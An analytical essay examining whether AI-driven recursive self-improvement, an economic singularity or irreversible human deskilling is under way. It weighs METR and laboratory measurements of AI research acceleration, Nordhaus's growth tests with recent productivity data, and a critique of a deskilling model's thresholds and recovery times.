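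- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stay constant.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Capability reaches infinity in a finite time.

Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine that can design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find or some necessary input runs short. Good inferred the explosion from that ability alone.

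Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software gets more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The return to research is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

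Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

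The conclusion is less secure than those two percentages make it seem. One of the other cited estimates of software efficiency growth is tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else gives a return to research of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which 9% would exceed. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. An average over eighteen months also hides any recent rise.

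Passing the threshold once would not guarantee a long runaway, because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. If two processes each use half of a company's computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total computing needed falls by slightly less than half. Further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think it is more likely in work that a computer can check automatically, such as making code run faster, than in work that depends on judgement.

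### Time horizons and the limit of the ruler

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. Its staff record how long human experts take on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to each AI model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

For several years the horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently about every four. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four while the horizon grew a hundredfold, then p would be about 1.12, and the horizon would become infinite about four years later. This calculation assumes that longer horizons caused the faster growth. The post *METR Time Horizons* instead attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and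 learns from its successes. That spending can't keep growing so fast once it takes up a large part of the budget, so the post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Part of the steeper trend came from a change in the tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones makes the trend steeper, although METR notes that the new doubling time was within the earlier margin of error.

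In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error affects old and new models alike, so it shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be too shallow if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest experts, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short and real progress would have been faster than the chart shows.

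By mid-2026, the best models had become too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

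Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, which is part of AI research, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern from a growth spurt in checkable work.

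### A break in Anthropic's trend

Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. It then gave METR eleven weeks inside the company to check, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement).

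METR estimated on 5 November that by October Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had previously, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for the report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its line.

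A statistician can test for a break of this kind by fitting one straight line to the scores, then two lines that meet at some date, and checking whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. Choosing the date after seeing the scores makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still above 5%. The usual remedy is to simulate many records with no break, search each for its largest apparent break, and count how often that break is as large as the one in the real data.

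A single jump can also look like a change of slope. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that three newer internal models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. His argument then depends largely on models that nobody outside the company can test independently. It would also matter whether the chart dates public and internal models in the same way, since a model plotted by the end of its training appears earlier than one plotted by its release.

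Readers can't check the explanation either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's description of itself, because METR had no model to sell and some of its staff had not expected to find much acceleration.

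### What the laboratories say about themselves

The most dramatic numbers come from Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model. In informal polls and interviews, they told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and at twice its old pace with it. AI would therefore multiply the pace by about 1.7, which is much less than the gains people estimate. Either people greatly overestimate their gains, or most of those gains do not lead to better models. Delay explains some of the difference, because people made most of the past year's progress using weaker models than the latest one.

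Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note published by METR (2026) in July, Thomas Kwa examined what the figure could mean. If a researcher spends half her time on code, and each project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, then even instant coding would let her finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore can't fit this simple model unless much of the code has little value. Coding could be at least 23 times as fast, with extra code worth little, or only moderately faster, with extra code worth a lot. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

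OpenAI has published more detail about actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI says that people remain central to the research. When it asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the agents would be multiplying output by about 1.7, far less than 12. OpenAI's figures for research activity do not establish that science is moving faster, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*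 points out.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to make the sceptics' case. He argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory because they favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can handle with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

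If we fit METR's kind of curve to each column of the table above, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks rises from roughly 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. As Naam says, that is far below the 16 hours at which METR's benchmark stopped being reliable. But it implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's four. When we extend the same curves to 80% reliability, the horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. Still, both sides may be right. Agents are quickly getting better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but only slowly at finishing short ones nearly every time, and they need that reliability to work without supervision.

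Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not released any as detailed as OpenAI's. He therefore does not answer METR's finding about Anthropic, where the acceleration seems largest.

### A loop that has started

Few of these researchers would deny that the loop has started, since AI now does a substantial part of AI research. But a doubling of the pace cannot show whether the loop has passed its threshold. If people keep adding researchers and chips at the old rate, a loop with a gain of one half, in which each round of feedback adds half as much as the last, doubles the pace of progress and then stops accelerating it. The estimate of 9% a point corresponds to a gain of about 0.56, which in the simplest case would multiply the pace by 2.3. METR's twofold speed-up is roughly what a loop well below its threshold would produce.

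A loop above its threshold would also look like this at an early stage. The best argument that Anthropic's loop has passed its threshold, or soon will, is how fast the gains have been growing. Self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, a doubling of research effort would pass the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. The polls were informal and measured people's productivity at their own jobs, not research effort, but even a heavily discounted figure would be well above the average of the previous eighteen months. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

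The best argument against runaway self-improvement is that nobody has seen AI progress accelerate while other inputs stayed constant. Training compute could still have been growing even if its growth did not speed up, and AI companies have been adding staff and chips extremely quickly. People also still choose the research directions, and METR's November tests suggest that models are weakest at this kind of judgement.

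The two accounts predict different things for the coming year. If the loop is below its threshold and outside inputs grow as before, Anthropic's scores should continue along the new line, adding about two years' worth of progress at the old pace by October 2027. If the pace doubles again over that time, the scores would add nearly three years' worth, and the line would visibly bend upwards. A company could get an answer sooner by running the randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, in which some researchers work with a more capable model than others, to measure how much more they achieve.

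## Does the economy show the acceleration that a singularity would bring?

AI could speed up its own development and still do little for the rest of the economy, because farms and factories need people, energy and materials as well as software. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) asked under what conditions better computers would make a whole economy grow without limit, then looked for signs of those conditions in US statistics. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. An economy growing that fast doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

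### When machines can replace workers

His answer depends on how easily firms can replace workers and other inputs with information capital (computers, software and similar assets). Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages.

Suppose a translation agency spends equal amounts on software and translators, and the price of software halves. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, the agency uses four times as much software per translator and spends twice as much on software as on translators. If the elasticity is 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much software per translator, and its spending on software falls to about 70% of its spending on translators. If the elasticity is 1, it still spends equal amounts on both.

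If the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on the input that improves fastest, so economic growth speeds up. Below 1, growth is limited by the input that improves slowest, and better computers eventually make no difference. For example, if capital initially earns 40% of all income, the elasticity is 0.5 and the number of workers stays fixed, even infinitely good machines would raise output by only two-thirds.

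Consumers can also speed up growth by spending more on whatever is getting cheaper, but this only raises the economy's growth rate towards that of its fastest-growing sector. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US consumption going back to 1929 and found that goods with falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending.

In the elastic case, capital ends up doing nearly all the work. Let h be the yearly improvement in capital, s the share of output that people reinvest, and Y/K the ratio of output to capital. The growth rate of output after t years is then

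g(t) = h + s × (Y/K)₀ × e^(ht)

With h at 10%, s at 20% and a starting ratio of 0.5, growth is 20% a year at first, 37% after ten years and 84% after twenty. Output stays finite on every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity like the one in the runaway equation for AI research.

In his simulation, Nordhaus kept the number of workers constant, let capital improve by 10% a year, and set the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages rise by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Innovation never speeds up in this model, and the acceleration comes entirely from replacing labour with capital.

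The timing is very sensitive to the elasticity. To raise capital's share of income from 40% to 80%, the amount of capital per worker, adjusted for quality, has to grow about 360 million-fold if the elasticity is 1.1, about 7,800-fold if it is 1.25, and 216-fold if it is 1.5. An elasticity of 1 is a threshold in the model because the long-run future differs on either side of it, but an economy that had just crossed it would look ordinary for generations.

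### Six tests and their results

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The last deals with the complaint that official statistics miss much of what computers contribute. If statisticians underestimated the computing power that airlines buy, for instance, airlines would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus therefore looked for unexplained productivity gains in industries outside information technology (IT).

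| Test | What the 2017 draft found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, with estimates on both sides | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive; about 100 years away |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
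| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, although the share of computers had recently fallen | Weakly positive; more than 100 years away |
| Unexplained gains outside the IT industries | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

The waiting times come from extending trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent rate of increase, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. That date assumes that technology keeps improving at its past pace. In the model, the logarithm of the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises in proportion to the growth of quality-adjusted capital per worker, so tripling that growth would cut the wait to a third.

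Nordhaus changed the tests between versions of the paper but reached the same conclusion. The first draft, Nordhaus (2015), also concluded that the singularity was not near. Futurism counted seven indicators in an early version, including a faster fall in the price of capital goods. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), has much the same six tests as the 2017 draft. In its opening pages, which a blog reposted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus calls the conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of "early warning signs".

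In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson thought the data had rejected one model of a singularity, but that the model set a good standard. He asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* applies a similar test to Kurzweil. By its calculation, his law of accelerating returns implied US growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Between then and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

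### Productivity since 2019

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of Nordhaus's tests and adds other measures, for a total of 12. On 1 July 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and concluded overall that there was "no decisive evidence".

A measure can earn the lab's highest rating, "strong", just by continuing an earlier rise. The lab compares recent data with what chance would produce if each measure had stopped trending in 2010, and it rates the top 5% of outcomes as strong. The lab describes both measures rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical trends.

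The lab saw no break in productivity growth, although growth has risen. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary official figures showing that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average since 1947. Figures for single quarters are also unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, which the bureau has since raised to 2.1%.

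Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford lab's director, is more optimistic than its ratings suggest. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson thinks firms are entering a "harvest phase". In this view, productivity follows a J-curve when a new technology arrives. Firms first spend time and money retraining staff and reorganising work, which produces nothing they can sell, and the gains come later.

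CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck, offers a more ordinary explanation for the faster productivity growth. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later hired fewer, so the same growth in output came from fewer additional hours. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted where growth in hours would slow or where productivity growth would speed up.

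Luck also cites a measure of total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, it grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. A data revision in March fits his account. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% because it lowered its estimate of hours worked and left output unchanged.

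Luck's industry data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so they can't rule out a later effect. A preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), *Is Software Eating the World?*, gives software a much larger role than Luck does. It attributes about half of US productivity growth, and half of its speed-up since 2017, to making and using software. Luck acknowledges that his reading would be in doubt if official figures badly mismeasured intangible capital such as software, and Bontadini and colleagues describe one way this happens. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, the national accounts may record an everyday expense, although the firm is in effect using capital.

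I find Luck's evidence on hours persuasive for the years up to 2024, but the dispute matters more for government budgets than for judging whether a singularity is under way. Even if AI caused the entire rise from 1.5% to 2.2%, economic growth would still be far below 20%.

### Capital, income and investment

Labour's share of output in US non-farm business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The remaining 47% goes to capital in Nordhaus's broad sense, which also includes depreciation and the income of the self-employed. If capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2097. The record low is therefore roughly in line with his old trend. A boom in data centres could also raise capital's share without making their owners richer, because chips lose their value within a few years and depreciation counts as capital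 income.

The ratio of capital to output is harder to interpret. The Stanford lab left this test out because a singularity could push the ratio either way. In Nordhaus's model, the direction depends on how statisticians measure capital. If they adjust for quality, so that a computer twice as good counts as two, capital rises relative to output for a long time and then levels off. If they count what firms paid, the ratio eventually falls, because each dollar of capital produces more every year. Official figures adjust for quality imperfectly. Luck finds that capital grew more slowly after 2022 than in 2013–19 while output grew at about the same rate, so the ratio did not accelerate up to 2025.

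In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter put capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about twice that for 2026. They calculate that this spending makes sense if the firms expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. The spending is evidence of what the firms expect, but their expectations could be wrong.

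Such spending can also raise growth before AI has produced anything. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that some economists credited AI spending with half or more of US growth in 2025, while others thought it contributed very little. They disagree about imports. A chip made in Taiwan counts as US investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, so buying it adds nothing directly to US output.

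Information capital has grown as a share of total capital since Nordhaus wrote. Computers and related equipment again make up as large a share of business equipment as they did in the early 2000s, reversing the decline he noticed. Software and research also make up a growing share of business assets. This test gives a more positive result than it did in 2017, though information capital is still far from dominating total capital.

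The elasticity remains uncertain. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if technology had favoured capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias towards one. The same data can therefore place the economy above or below the threshold, depending on the assumption. Bontadini and colleagues warn that newer estimates mostly reflect a few companies that build AI, and these companies may replace labour with software far more readily than a hospital or a builder can.

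There is also little sign of hidden gains outside IT. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software producers make up about 6% of the non-farm economy but account for more than 40% of the speed-up in total factor productivity. The Stanford lab hopes to add a measure that includes the value of free digital goods, which ordinary output figures largely miss.

### From faster tasks to finished work

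Experiments on single tasks show much larger gains than the national figures do. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour. In trials at three companies, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more coding tasks.

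The gains often shrink by the time a product is finished. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reported on more than 10,000 programmers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, but reviewing each change took 91% longer, and Faros found no significant link between AI use and company-wide performance. Faros compared existing teams rather than running an experiment, so other differences between the teams may have affected the results.

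Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records for 2023 and 2024. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time, but the chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours. Earnings are an imperfect measure of output, since a firm can keep the gains or let its staff work at an easier pace.

Bontadini and colleagues draw on the "weak links" explanation from economics, in which speeding up one step achieves little while the other necessary steps stay slow, as with Kwa's researcher who spends half her time on code. The explanation also implies that gains could arrive suddenly once AI can do the last slow step, so small gains today do not prove that gains will stay small.

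### Do these figures move too late?

Someone who believes in a singularity can object that all these statistics measure its consequences, so they could miss one that has already begun. Firms have to buy the technology, learn to use it and reorganise before output rises, and the government publishes detailed industry data a year or two after that. Kokotajlo argued that people could lose the chance to change course before growth speeds up. Nordhaus's model partly supports the objection, since crossing its threshold has no visible effect for decades.

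Nordhaus's data also cover only a short period. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a randomised version of the runaway-growth equation to about 12,000 years of world output, and his median estimate for when output would become infinite was 2047. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's article, one participant argues that periods of slow growth tend to persist, so the stagnation of recent decades should push such a date back by at least 20 to 40 years. The participant also notes that rising population may have driven the earlier acceleration, and that this is unlikely to continue.

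The objection is a good reason not to treat normal growth as proof of safety. But it doesn't support the claim that civilisation has already changed, because such a change should eventually be visible in what people produce, earn or do. If the effects are still to come, the claim is a forecast and needs a date.

If people expect growth to accelerate, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise before it does. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay them more. A common textbook rule sets the real rate at about 1% plus expected growth, so expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. The Stanford lab reports that ten-year real rates are elevated but within their historical range. Investors therefore do not seem to expect explosive growth within the decade, although they could be mistaken.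 Heavy government borrowing can also raise rates.

Another early measure is the share of the price of electronics that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. The rest goes to workers, including those who mined the metals and drove the trucks. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any human labour. The lab finds that this share is flat or falling slightly.

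Several readings would change the verdict, especially if they came together and lasted for a few years:

- US output grows by more than 5% a year, the pace of the late 1990s, while total hours of work stay flat.
- Adjusted total factor productivity grows faster than in its best decade of the last century, and the industries that use AI most gain the most.
- Capital's share of income rises by 2 points a year instead of half a point, which would take it to 80% by about 2043.
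- Capital's part of the price of electronics climbs steeply towards 100%.

If hiring recovers and productivity growth drops back to 1.5%, Luck's explanation will look right.

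## Has reliance on AI passed a point from which human skill cannot recover?

When a tool takes over a task, people may lose the skill through lack of practice. Researchers call this deskilling. Many writers say that AI is causing it, but few say where the point of no return lies. *The enrichment paradox* (March 2026), by the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, places that point at a particular level of AI capability, which by the paper's measure GPT-4 reached in March 2023.

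### Skill and delegation

The model tracks two quantities between 0 and 1. H is human skill, and D is the share of tasks that people hand over to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, at a rate α, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate β on the tasks they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again.

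In the second equation, K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ is how strongly they respond) and when others around them delegate (δ is the strength of this social pressure).

The paper's usual values are 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β. Someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work gains about 0.007 per step from practice and loses about 0.002 to forgetting, so the skill grows. If the same person delegates more than about a quarter of the work, the skill declines.

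If K is below 1, the model has two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. The second resembles *Buchnera*, which depends on its aphid for the functions it has lost. An unstable point lies between them, and small differences near it determine which state people reach. At K = 1 the skilled state stops being stable, so everyone who delegates at all eventually becomes dependent.

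### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

In the equations, the threshold is K = 1. The figure of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people who start with an average skill of 0.8, delegate about a tenth of their tasks, and experience random shocks. After 200 steps, average skill is above 0.80 if K is below 0.80. It is 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park, Kim and Han define the threshold as the value of K where this final average falls most steeply as K increases.

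The threshold of 0.85 depends on people's initial skill as well as on the AI. In a supplementary analysis that starts people at a skill level of 0.95 with very little delegation, the paper reports no collapse until K reaches 1. A profession of experts could therefore stay skilled while using an AI that would make a less practised group dependent.

To calculate K for real systems, the paper divides an AI model's score on a test by the score of human experts, caps the result at 1, and averages over four tests: the MMLU exam, a programming test, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam for lawyers. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1 gets 0.96. GPT-4 is above the threshold of 0.85 only because of a disputed bar exam result, and a lower estimate of that result would reduce its K to 0.83. Later models are clearly above the threshold.

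Matching experts on exams is much easier than doing their jobs, as OpenAI's figures on its research agents show. If K measured success at real research tasks that take several hours, it would still be far below 0.85. The model's steps also have no set length in calendar time, so the crossing in 2023 gives no date by which a collapse should appear.

### Fitting the model to data

Park, Kim and Han estimated the forgetting rate in four fields:

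| Field | Loss | Time with the tool | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 a month |
| Flying with an autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 a month |

Each rate comes from a single measured loss. As the authors acknowledge, any formula with one adjustable rate would fit a single number perfectly. These fits therefore cannot show that the equations are right. Some of the losses are also rough conversions. In the flying study, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness, and the paper treats this as a 38% loss of skill.

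A second test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The average for OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. With internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. Two simpler models fit slightly better but use more constants. On a standard measure that penalises extra constants (lower is better), the new model gets 521, compared with 547 and 541 for the simpler models.

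This comparison is unfair to the simpler models. The new model's equation needs a starting value for each country, because countries such as Finland and Indonesia began at very different levels. The paper's count of three constants for the new model leaves out these values, although the simpler models' counts include them. Adding 15 starting values would raise the new model's score by about 69, to roughly 590, which would put it last.

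The survey's next round can be used to test the fitted rates on new data. With nearly universal internet use, those rates imply that mathematics scores should have fallen by about 5 points between 2022 and 2025. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports a fall of 9 points in mathematics and 14 in reading, with no change in science. The mathematics and reading averages are the lowest the survey has recorded (OECD, 2026). Mathematics scores fell as predicted, but a general loss of thinking skill should have lowered science scores too. Each round also tests different children, so falling scores mean that newer pupils have learned less, not that pupils have lost skills they once had. The pandemic and changes in schooling could explain much of the decline, as Park, Kim and Han acknowledge.

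They also acknowledge that the threshold is "not a direct empirical observation". In their view, the data support the forgetting rates but not the existence of two stable states or a tipping point between them.

### How long recovery takes in the model

The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. In the supplement's supporting calculation, someone with no skill who gives up AI completely supposedly takes about 1/(αε) steps to reach a skill of one half. With ε at 0.01, that is 100/α, or 2,000 steps when α is 0.05.

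The equation gives a much shorter time. With D at zero, it becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), and the time to go from nothing to one half is

T = [ln((0.5 + ε)/0.5) + ln(1/ε)] / (α(1 + ε))

For ε = 0.01 this is about 4.6/α, or 92 steps. Each gain in skill speeds up further learning, so H + ε doubles about every 14 steps at first. It has to grow from 0.01 to 0.51, which takes fewer than six doublings. The longer estimate in effect assumes instead that people keep learning as slowly as they did at the start.

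The paper's own runs support the shorter recovery time. Recovery took 77.8 steps for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25, which matches the equation if people start with a skill of 0.01 instead of zero. Making ε 25 times smaller made recovery only 2.8 times longer, but recovery would have become 25 times longer if the time were 1/(αε) steps.

The recovery time in years depends on α, for which the paper gives very different values. For the four fields it sets α to 1, so someone with no skill would regain half of it in under five sessions, weeks or months. Nobody measured this, because the data contain no recoveries. The PISA fit gives an α of 0.013 a year, at which the same recovery would take about 350 years, with a range from 120 to 570.

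That slow rate describes how national averages change when schools are already teaching everyone, not how fast a person learns. On the model's scale, a pupil with the average score of 2003 has a skill of 0.64. At the PISA rate, someone starting from zero would take nearly 400 years to reach that level, even without any technology, whereas real pupils reach it in about ten years of school.

The PISA fit doesn't support the claim about a decade either. Its forgetting rate is also very low, so ten years of complete delegation would remove only 4% of a society's skill. With the paper's usual values and a step of one month, the same ten years would lower skill from 1 to 0.03, but practice without AI would bring it back to 0.9 in nine years. A decade of delegation would take centuries to recover from only if one combined fast forgetting from one field with slow learning from another.

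A profession could still recover more slowly than a person, because its last experts might retire before teaching anyone. The paper treats this as a lower ε, and sensibly recommends keeping training programmes and written records. But recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 would only double the time, to about 9.2/α.

### Why people would stay dependent

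In the model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating. Once they have no skill, the AI is better at everything, so delegating is always the sensible choice and they get no practice. Social pressure alone is also enough to keep them dependent. Even if K fell to zero, people in the dependent state would keep giving all their work to a machine that could do none of it, which seems implausible for anyone who needed the work done.

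In the equations, the effect of a temporary ban also depends on K and on how long the ban lasts. With K = 0.9 and γ and δ both at 0.5, the paper's usual values, suppose the ban ends when skill has recovered to 0.5 and people then give the AI one task in a hundred. Delegation passes 0.5 again in under 30 steps, and skill peaks at about 0.73 before it collapses. If the ban lasts until skill reaches 0.9, which takes about 135 steps starting from no skill, people keep their skill after the AI returns. If K is 1, they eventually lose it again however long the ban lasted.

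This change is irreversible in the sense that the people who could reverse it don't want to, and it shares some of the coordination problem of the QWERTY keyboard. An employer or a regulator could overcome this by requiring practice. In the paper's simulations at K = 0.9, working without AI one day in five raises the final skill level from 0.16 to 0.31, and doing so two days in five raises it to 0.53. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots regularly fly by hand.

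*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reaches a similar view without equations. It describes deskilling as the easiest harm to remedy in principle, because people can resume the practice that AI displaced. A different harm is never learning the skill at all, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling" and distinguishes from "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes. The model cannot represent the difference between a lapsed expert and a beginner, because it treats them as identical if they have the same H.

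### Students who practised with GPT-4

Most experiments on AI and skill measure whether people learn, not whether they forget. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best known, a field experiment that tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group used a version that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version that drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only their textbooks and notes (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

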